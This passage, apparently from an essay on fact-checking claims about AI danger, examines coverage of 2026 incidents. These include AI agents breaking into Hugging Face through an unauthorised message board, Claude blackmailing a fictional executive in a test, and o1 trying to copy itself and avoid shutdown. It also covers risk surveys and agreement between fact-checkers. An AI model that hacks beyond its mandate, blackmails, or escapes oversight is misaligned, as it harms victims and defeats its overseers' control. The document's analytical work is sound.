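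Much of the remaining argument was about the word "rogue". Scientific American published two articles on the same day that described the agent differently. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) said that the agent "ran amok". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted the security researcher Alan Woodward, who said that it had done what it was asked to do and had "not gone rogue". In Tuquero's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the word for agents that take actions their instructions did not spell out. The agents went rogue by that definition, but not if the word means rebellion. A fact-checker who rated "AI agents went rogue" without choosing a definition would be judging the choice of word rather than what the agents did.

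Other critics thought the coverage made the agents sound too powerful. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server "rather than 'cheating' or 'hacking'". The first claim is well supported. Researcher Gary Marcus told PBS that OpenAI's monitoring had been very weak and deserved as much attention as the agents' abilities. But stealing another company's data is still hacking, even if the agents were poorly contained.

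### Did the companies stage it?

The break-ins also led some people to suspect that AI companies were exaggerating or even staging such incidents to advertise how powerful their products were. Less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that holes were appearing in the company's story. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents a few days later, the founder of a security firm called the disclosure "quite an unimpressive marketing move", according to *Anthropic perdió el control de Claude* (Scroxton, 2026).

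These are reasons to read the companies' accounts critically, but a company can also profit from publicising a real event. The best evidence against staging comes from the victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. If the attack had been a hoax, Hugging Face would have had to mislead both the specialists and law enforcement.

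Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and some 700 joined a hack lasting several days. The investigators relied on access that OpenAI gave them, so OpenAI could have influenced some of the details, but they are much less likely to have mistaken a performance for a hack of that size.

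No fact-checker appears to have ruled on the staging claim. This evidence would justify rating "OpenAI staged the hack" False, but it would not settle whether OpenAI described the hack in a way that served its own interests.

### Black October

In October 2026, a string of security scares trended on X as "Black October". The most serious involved PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let attackers take over unpatched servers running PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Bored Panda, an entertainment site, ran the headline "AI Agent Swarms Are Hacking 'Half The Internet'".

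Almost every part of that headline has some basis in fact. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, and attackers exploited them. Bored Panda's own article cites Amazon's report of attempts from 17 October, and the US government's cybersecurity agency confirmed active exploitation on 26 October. Large numbers of government, university and news sites went offline, but administrators had taken many of them down as a precaution while they installed the fix. Raw Story's *Mass ‘Black October’ panic as insiders suddenly whisper about possible internet lockdowns* (2026) lists Australia's national cybersecurity website among them. The 70 percent figure is the share of sites that use PHP, not the share that were vulnerable, attacked or breached, and none of these reports supports the claim that swarms of AI agents were hacking half the internet.

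Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some American banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts, and that a few had apparently done more than the customers asked. Reuters could not verify this, and Axios did not report that anyone had lost money. Most of the agents had used the customer's own login, with permission. On the same day, Florida's governor imagined rogue agents emptying millions of accounts, and a software developer said a bank run was imminent. Raw Story distinguished the report from the speculation but put both under a headline about "panic".

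Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, came closest to a fact-check of the whole month. Lake distinguished incidents in which people used AI as a weapon, incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised, and incidents caused by human error. One of the agent incidents shows why a fact-checker shouldn't stop at the developer's own account, which in this case made the model sound more dangerous than it was. Anthropic first told Axios that a Claude model had bypassed a paywall to reach election data in the state of Georgia. The state then announced that Anthropic had confirmed there was no bypass, and that the model had used a public data site.

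No fact-checker appears to have rated the "half the internet" posts. They would have been a good subject because they described a real emergency with a specific but wrong number.

### Four recurring distortions

**Some news reports described a test as if it were a deployment.** This happened again with the Claude story in May 2026, when Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil. dev.ua's *Claude blackmailed his boss by threatening to expose his extramarital affair* said that Claude had begun to blackmail "users". Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, made the same mistake in the headline and mentioned the fictional company further down. Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, added "The executive did not exist", which was enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

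**A rare result becomes typical.** The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape* used "will" for behaviour with a measured rate of 2 percent. Quoting the rate would correct that headline, but a rate can also mislead. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* notes that Anthropic later ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, according to The Next Web (2026). But the testers had built a situation with few other options. A caveat quoted in Fortune (2025) was that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives". A fact-checker has to report both how often the model showed the behaviour and how unusual the situation was.

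**Some reports present an instructed goal as a spontaneous one.** The Express Tribune's *New chatgpt model o1 caught lying, avoiding shutdown in safety tests* (2024) announced the model's "apparent self-awareness" beneath the headline but mentioned the order to succeed "at all costs" only in the body. PolitiFact's explainer makes a milder version of the same mistake. Its headline on PBS describes agents hacking "without any input from humans", although the article explains that people had set the agents a test and lowered their safeguards. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so "without instructions to hack" would have been accurate and almost as alarming.

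**Some reports mistake a precaution for an attack.** Black October is the clearest example, since a website that its owner has switched off looks the same to a visitor as one that a hacker has brought down. In the 2017 chatbot story, similarly, a routine decision by the people in charge was taken as a sign that they had lost control.

These distortions call for different verdicts. A post that describes a test as a deployment, or a precaution as an attack, reports an event that never happened, and a fact-checker can rate that statement False. If a post instead omits how often the behavior occurred, or what the AI was instructed to do, the event is still real, but the AI seems more dangerous or more independent than the test showed. Readers then need the missing information more than a harsher rating.

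## Can a statement about what AI could or will do be fact-checked?

Fact-checkers can partly check a statement about what AI could or will do. They cannot yet verify a forecast, but they can examine the evidence offered for it, such as a test result or a survey of experts. Scholars have argued about the limits of such checking since 2013, and many fact-checkers refuse to rate predictions.

### The argument over predictions

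In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected to calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the event, and to rating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one. In their view, both habits come from a belief that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for honest disagreement about facts and leads fact-checkers to see a politician's contrary view as a lie.

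In 2008, PolitiFact rated as True Barack Obama's statement that people who liked their insurance could keep it under his proposed health reform. In 2013, after insurers had cancelled millions of policies, PolitiFact named the promise its Lie of the Year. The evidence available in 2008 could show what the plan proposed, but not what insurers would do five years later.

Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly, and had offered no numbers for some of their criticisms. Amazeen's own study found a high level of consistency in fact-checking. But Uscinski (2015) pointed out in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement does not prove accuracy, because fact-checkers may share the same political biases. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the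 difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about disputed causes.

Uscinski is right about this difference, and the drone story shows why agreement can be weak evidence even about the past. All six fact-checkers relied on the same retraction and the same denial, so their six rulings were hardly better evidence than one. Claims about causes are also hard to fact-check in AI stories. Whether OpenAI's agents or its poor containment "caused" the Hugging Face break-in depends partly on what one expects of a developer, and fact-checkers can't settle that from log files.

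A forecast usually comes with claims that fact-checkers can check today. Someone who predicts an AI-caused blackout, for example, may cite an incident, a test or a survey, and may misreport it. Fact-checkers should check these claims even when they decline to rate the forecast.

The dispute later moved on to academic research. In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argued that researchers often call claims false without a reliable way to establish that they are. They recommended more exact descriptions, such as "disputed by fact-checkers". They also argued, unconvincingly, that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim because everyone would see that it was false. People believed the false story about the massacre of 29 scientists because they had not looked into it. But the recommendation suits AI claims well, since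 "no published test has shown this" is often the most that a fact-checker can establish.

### What the published rules exclude

FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, does not check predictions. It can check a claim that cross-border trade rose by 100 percent in the last two years, but it calls a claim that trade will rise that much over the next two "speculative and out of our reach". The Irish news site The Journal also rules out predictions, along with people's beliefs and claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

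Other rules are less definite. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable", excludes opinions and allows for hyperbole. In a report on the approach of PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers, described fact-checking as being about facts, "not opinions and predictions". But a forecast can be rooted in a verifiable fact without being a verifiable fact itself. In Britain, Channel 4, the BBC and Full Fact have all tried to check predictions, with mixed results.

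Full Fact (2025) warns that some statements that look factual are really opinions, which it cannot check. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, its staff check a claim's underlying assumption as well as the evidence cited, because correct information can support a misleading point. Suppose someone posts that AI will soon escape human control because OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in 2 percent of runs in one test. The figure is right, but the person is also assuming that a model will behave in ordinary use as it did in a scenario designed to elicit copying. A fact-checker can say how much evidence there is for that assumption.

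Meta's rules do not mention predictions. According to Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise*, partners leave aside posts without a verifiable claim, as well as general opinion that does not spread false information. Facebook has clarified that calling something an opinion does not give it "a free pass" (Poynter, 2020). In Meta's example, a post that advocates a policy change can be rated Partly False if one of the several key claims supporting it is provably false. A fact-checker could therefore rate "Governments should ban AI agents, because one locked out crane operators last month" without judging the proposed ban.

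Meta's definition of False covers claims that are "impossible" and conspiracy theories that reach "an implausible conclusion". A fact-checker who regards an AI takeover as science fiction might apply either phrase to a forecast of one. That would stretch the rule, because Meta's examples all concern past or present matters, such as an invented natural disaster or a company accused of secret drug trafficking.

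In a commentary, AEI, an American free-market think tank, calls for a much narrower practice. AEI complains that the International Fact-Checking Network's code never defines "fact", and objects to a FactCheck.org headline that reported "no evidence" for Donald Trump's claims about rigged job figures. AEI argues that nobody can prove such a statement because nobody can search all existing information. This standard is too strict, because it would prevent fact-checkers from ruling on almost any invented incident, even the massacre of 29 scientists, where the absence of reports was strong evidence that it never happened.

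Readers find these distinctions difficult. Merpert and colleagues (2018), in *Is That Even Checkable?*, tested whether people could pick out the checkable statements in political speech, and many struggled. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey in which Americans sorted 12 claims into statements of fact and statements of opinion. The mean score was 59.9 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 45.7 percent of respondents did no better than chance. Only 26 percent recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact, though an incorrect one. Mettler and Mondak suspect many of the others thought the claim was wrong but felt people were entitled to their opinion.

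Mettler and Mondak treat predictions as borderline cases because evidence is relevant to them but doesn't settle them. In an earlier Pew survey, most respondents classified a prediction about terrorism as opinion. A fact-checker who declines to rate a forecast about AI should therefore explain why. Otherwise, readers may conclude that the forecast is a matter of taste and that evidence is irrelevant to it.

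### Four statements about the same behaviour

A claim that AI could do something needs different evidence from a claim that it probably will. This applies, for example, to claims about an AI agent breaking into another company's computers without being told to.

| Statement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "An agent did this in a test" | Logs, the developer's report, the victim's own records | Records showing that the test never took place or went differently |
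| "Current agents can do this" | One well-documented success, with its conditions | Repeated failures when skilled testers tried hard to make it happen |
| "Agents could do this" | A known mechanism, partial successes, a trend in test results | A specific obstacle that agents would have to overcome |
| "Agents will probably do this" | Past frequency, reasoned forecasts, the forecasters' record | Mainly the outcome, and then only for a forecast with a date |

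The Hugging Face break-in confirms the statement about the test. It also confirms the statement about what current agents can do, for agents with similar abilities and similarly weak restrictions. Failure is much weaker evidence that agents can't do something. An agent may fail a hundred times because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, so "nobody has shown that agents can do this" is usually safer than "agents cannot do this". An attempt also doesn't prove that an agent could succeed. o1's attempts to copy itself showed what the model would try in those conditions, but not that it could have escaped onto an outside server.

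"Could" is the hardest of these words because people use it in several senses. It may mean only that no law of nature forbids an outcome, that existing methods would be enough to bring it about, or that it is likely enough to plan for. Colonel Hamilton's "plausible outcome" was closest to the third sense. A fact-checker should ask the speaker which sense they intend and what would count against the statement, because if nothing would, there is no claim to check.

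A probability can be checked only in a limited way. If someone gives an event a 10 percent chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been good. Researchers score forecasters on many questions, often using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, and lower scores are better. If a hundred such forecasts are well calibrated, about ten of the events should occur. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored this way because extinction can happen only once, nobody would be left to record it, and a forecast without an end date can never turn out wrong.

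### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) draws a related distinction for governments between actual harms, which it calls AI incidents, and potential dangers, which it calls AI hazards. It grades both by severity. Experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months to produce the definitions, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

Under the definitions reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, an incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance of the same kind that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

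The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition of an incident because the agents intruded on a real company. The test in which Claude threatened a fictional engineer harmed nobody, so it was at most a hazard. The drone attack was neither an incident nor a hazard, because no test took place. It was a thought experiment, and even one with a plausible outcome is not an event in which anyone developed or used an AI system.

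"A system did X in a test" describes an incident if real harm followed and a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed. "Current systems can do X" may describe a hazard when people have access to those systems, because the definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events. "Systems could do X" says only that something is plausible, while a hazard also requires an actual event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. "Systems will probably do X" goes further than either term, since plausible events are often unlikely.

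This is useful because part of a hazard can be checked. A fact-checker can establish whether the test took place and then separately give reasons for thinking it could lead to harm. But the definition sets no probability for "plausibly", so two careful people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether something was a hazard.

### Half of AI researchers and a 10 percent chance

One of the most repeated statements about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. It became popular in 2023 through a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group. The statement reports a forecast by survey respondents, and fact-checkers can check whether it reports the survey accurately.

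The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) responded. In one question, the group asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of the answers were 10 percent or higher.

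AI Impacts asked only some participants this question, and 162 answered. "Half of AI researchers" therefore means about 81 people. If those 162 were a random sample of all participants, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

The people who did not respond are a greater source of doubt. Suppose that half of the 738 respondents would have given at least 10 percent. The share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 8.5 percent, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to 91.5 percent, if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey data alone cannot rule them out.

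The popular version also mentions only extinction, while the question covered permanent disempowerment too, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future. When AI Impacts asked about future AI advances in general, without mentioning loss of control, the median was 5 percent. The narrower question drew the higher median, even though a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that many respondents did not have a firm number in mind.

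AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. "Half" is at the top of that range. The response rate was about 15 percent. AI Impacts gave people few clues about the subject before they agreed to take part, to limit bias.

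News reports of the 2023 survey made a different mistake. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) said experts gave "an average estimate of 5%", which was the median. The mean answers to the questions about extinction or disempowerment were between 14 and 19 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only "average" cannot tell whether it refers to the median or the mean.

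Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a good reason to ask researchers about other things, but it does not change their answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, argues that misunderstandings have made the methods look less robust than they are. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

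A fair ruling on the popular claim might read: "About half of the 162 researchers who answered this question in 2022 gave a probability of 10 percent or more. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and most of the researchers invited did not take part. In a larger 2023 survey, the share was between 38 and 51 percent. These answers are forecasts, and nobody can yet say whether they are right." A fact-checker can confirm every sentence of this ruling except the last. The survey results would not justify calling the danger itself true or false.

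Even specialists can misreport a forecast. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its panel of AI experts. It had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, but its report presented the answer as the probability of that scenario. After readers objected, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can differ greatly from the probability. If every expert were certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and 77 percent a slower scenario, "rapid" would have no chance of winning the vote.

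### Putting a likelihood into words

Most people describe likelihood in vague words. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An official estimate in 1951 had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

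Some institutions have since assigned numbers to the words they use for probability. The table compares the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US intelligence analysts must follow.

| IPCC term | Range | US intelligence term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
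| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The two scales conflict in places. An event with a 60 percent chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. A fact-checker who uses one of these words without giving its range does not make the forecast clearer.

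Both institutions also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. A forecaster might give a blackout a 10 percent chance because engineers have studied the risk closely, or because nobody knows the risk and 10 percent seemed a reasonable guess. Most estimates of extinction risk from AI are closer to guesses, and readers should know that.

People do not read the words on a probability scale as its designers intended, so publishing the scale is not enough. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested IPCC sentences on members of the public in 24 countries. People interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC meant, reading "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the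 official meaning. Readers told that experts think an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore imagine a higher probability than the experts gave.

Phrases that express similar probabilities can also affect readers differently. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, found that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help than if its success was "quite uncertain", although they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. A fact-checker could accurately call a 5 percent chance of catastrophe "a real possibility" or "unlikely", but either choice would influence the reader, which is a good reason to print the number.

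Admitting uncertainty about a figure may reduce trust less than journalists sometimes fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports experiments on this with more than 5,000 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but had little effect on their trust in it or in its source. Vague verbal statements, such as one that the figure could be higher or lower, reduced trust more, though the effect was still small. The figures were estimates of present facts, so the result may not carry over fully to forecasts about AI.

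*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and margins of error usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of scientists disagreeing more often had negative ones. Fact-checkers should still report disagreement about AI risk, because experts do disagree and hiding it would mislead people, but they can tell readers how large the disagreement is.

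### Reporting experts who disagree

Journalists usually handle disputed claims by quoting one expert on each side, which can mislead readers even when the story includes the correct figures. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave participants a count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

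For AI, the danger of false balance depends on the statement. The evidence that the July break-in was real is strong, so a fact-checker who gives a sceptic equal space to call it staged misleads readers. Experts have no consensus on the probability of extinction, so the more likely mistake there is to report that they agree, whether in warning of the risk or in dismissing it. A fact-checker can easily find a few experts to support either version.

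Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, debated risks to humanity for months. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. Quoting two people cannot convey that range, and both would probably come from near its ends, because people there tend to be the most quotable.

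A fact-checker can give the median forecast and the spread, and name the group that was asked. Specialists know the technology better, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may also be more likely to specialise in its risks. Superforecasters have a proven record, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. Neither group has a record on questions like this one, so a fact-checker has no sound basis for telling readers that one of the medians is correct.

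## How often do fact-checkers agree with one another?

Two fact-checkers seldom check the same claim. When they do, they almost never reach opposite conclusions, but they choose different ratings about a third of the time. Most of this evidence comes from American politics, and no published study appears to have measured agreement on claims about AI.

Published rates of agreement vary widely. In one comparison of campaign advertisements, fact-checkers agreed on nearly every claim. In another study, three professionals all gave the same verdict on only half of the articles. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers grouped the ratings, matched the claims and chose the material.

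### Agreement on what to check

Fact-checkers can agree on which claims to check without agreeing on the verdicts, and vice versa. At least six ruled on the claim that a drone attacked its operator, while none appears to have rated the story of Claude's blackmail.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Between September 2013 and November 2016, PolitiFact published 1,178 checks of statements by presidential candidates and the Post published 325, but only 77 statements appeared in both sets. Overlap was also low in *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 118,112 fact-checks in English from 39 organisations. Software identified about 6 percent of them as dealing with a claim that another organisation had also checked.

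In one comparison, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found much higher overlap. Of 513 statements by President Trump that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, 77 percent were also in the Washington Post's database. But the Post had tried to log every false or misleading statement of his presidency and had collected 30,573. More selective fact-checkers overlapped far less. Of 100 PolitiFact checks drawn at random, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8.

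A reader who looks for a second opinion on a verdict will therefore usually not find one.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims to which two fact-checkers give the same verdict. This share can be misleadingly high because most of the claims they check are false. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes' rated a claim True or Mostly True. Two people who answered "False" almost every time, without looking at any evidence, would agree very often.

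Kappa corrects for this. Researchers first work out how often two raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. They then calculate how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 viral claims about AI, with these results:

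| | Second fact-checker: False | Second fact-checker: True |
|---|---|---|
| **First fact-checker: False** | 91 | 4 |
| **First fact-checker: True** | 4 | 1 |

The two fact-checkers agree on 92 claims out of 100. But each rates 95 percent of the claims False, so by chance both would say False on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, and both would say True on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since each fact-checker rated five claims True and they agreed on only one of them. If they had agreed on 92 claims while each rating half of them True, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.84.

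Kappa can be very low when most claims in a sample get the same rating, even if the fact-checkers seldom disagree, so a study should also report the raw percentage of agreement. In its basic form, kappa also counts a disagreement between False and Mostly False as heavily as one between False and True.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a good score. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, gives a common scale for kappa in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026), which compares companies that rate news pages for advertisers, cites a stricter standard for a closely related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Under that standard, alpha should be at least 0.8, and values down to 0.67 support only tentative conclusions. None of the kappas or alphas reported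 below for fact-checkers reaches 0.67.

### Broad and narrow categories

The near-perfect scores come from Amazeen, who compared how three American fact-checkers judged television advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. According to the table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, the fact-checkers agreed on 95 to 100 percent of claims, depending on the year and which of them had covered the advertisement, or about three disagreements in 150 claims.

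Poynter (2017) reported that Amazeen treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same because the fact-checkers' rating scales did not match, so a "Mostly False" and a "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's harshest rating, would count as agreement. Fact-checkers also tend to pick advertisements that look misleading, so chance agreement was probably high. The result is good evidence that fact-checkers rarely contradict one another outright, but we can learn little from it about whether they would choose the same rating.

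Lim kept the categories separate and found much less agreement. According to Altuncu and colleagues, the two fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 49 of the 77 statements they both rated, or 64 percent. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements around "Half True" or "Mostly False". In the abstract of a 2017 draft, Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and described it as much lower than social scientists accept when they classify material (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, 2017).

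The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines about fact-checkers who could not agree on what was true. Poynter pointed out that neither fact-checker had rated a statement true that the other had rated false. Lim had converted both scales to five steps, then split each into accurate and inaccurate halves. PolitiFact's "Half True" and "Mostly False" fell on different sides of the split, so neighbouring ratings became opposites. Amazeen had also reduced the ratings to two groups, but had put the line at the edge of the scale, where few claims fall, rather than in the middle, where many of the disputed ones do.

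Markowitz and colleagues compared degrees of falsehood using 109 of Trump's statements that had both a Pinocchio rating from the Post and a PolitiFact rating. The correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell exactly together. The fact-checkers agreed almost perfectly on the statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but those it rated "Half True" had a seemingly random spread of Pinocchios. When Trump said that he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him four Pinocchios, its worst rating. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land. The two organisations knew the same facts but disagreed about how much credit to give a statement for being true in small part.

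Markowitz and colleagues also concluded that PolitiFact and the Post agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false. They found only one possible conflict among 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. But the Post's database contained only statements that it considered false or misleading, so the comparison could detect a conflict only when PolitiFact had given the more favourable rating. If PolitiFact rated a statement False and the Post's staff thought it was true, the statement would be missing from the database, and the researchers would have counted it as one that the Post had not selected. Their check against Snopes and FactCheck.org did not have this problem and found no conflicts, though it covered only 21 statements.

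### When a disagreement is about two different claims

Lee and colleagues made the largest comparison of verdicts. They used software to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between January 2016 and August 2022, and found 749 matching pairs. The ratings were the same for 521 of these pairs (69.6 percent). This rate of agreement is close to Lim's result. Altuncu and colleagues cite a similar result from Brazil, where five organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks during the 2022 election.

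Lee and colleagues then read all 228 pairs with different ratings to find out why they differed:

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The two claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| Snopes ruled early and chose Unproven, PolitiFact chose False | 13 |
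| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

In a quarter of the apparent disagreements, therefore, the fact-checkers were rating different claims. In one pair, Snopes rated as True a claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, while PolitiFact rated as False a claim that only one person died. The two verdicts are compatible, but a reader who saw only the topic and the ratings would think they conflicted. The Facebook chatbot story may have received different ratings for the same reason.

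The single contradiction also came from the wording. Ben Carson wrote in 2014 that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" referred to them and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

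Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement was high, with one conflict in 749 pairs. That is fair if a conflict means that two organisations contradicted each other about the facts, but it overstates the agreement that readers see. The 59 differences of focus include a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes rated it False because salaries had not changed since 2009, and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because office budgets had gone up. Neither organisation made a mistake, but they judged the same claim differently. If differences of focus and timing count as disagreements along with the one contradiction, and the 57 mismatched pairs are excluded, fact-checkers disagreed in 73 of 692 pairs, or about one in ten.

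Even this figure is probably a little low. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, but their software made mistakes in both groups. In a test on Lim's hand-labelled data, one in four of the pairs it matched were different claims. If the same is true of the 521 agreeing pairs, about 130 of them were different claims that happened to get the same rating. Removing the mismatches from both groups would put agreement back at about 70 percent, and the 73 disagreements would make up about 13 percent of the genuine pairs.

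The 13 differences in timing raise another problem, because a later verdict isn't always independent of an earlier one. Snopes gave a rating of Unproven to the claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False, in an article that cited Snopes. The American Press Institute notes that fact-checkers often link to one another's reporting, so some of the agreement in archives of published fact-checks may exist because one fact-checker had read the other.

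### Panels that cannot choose their material

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by hiring fact-checkers to judge the same material separately. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) gave three experienced freelance fact-checkers 207 articles from Facebook. Facebook's software had prioritised articles that were widely shared, concerned civic or health topics, or looked likely to be misleading. Each researched the articles alone and rated the central claim as True, Misleading, False or Not sure.

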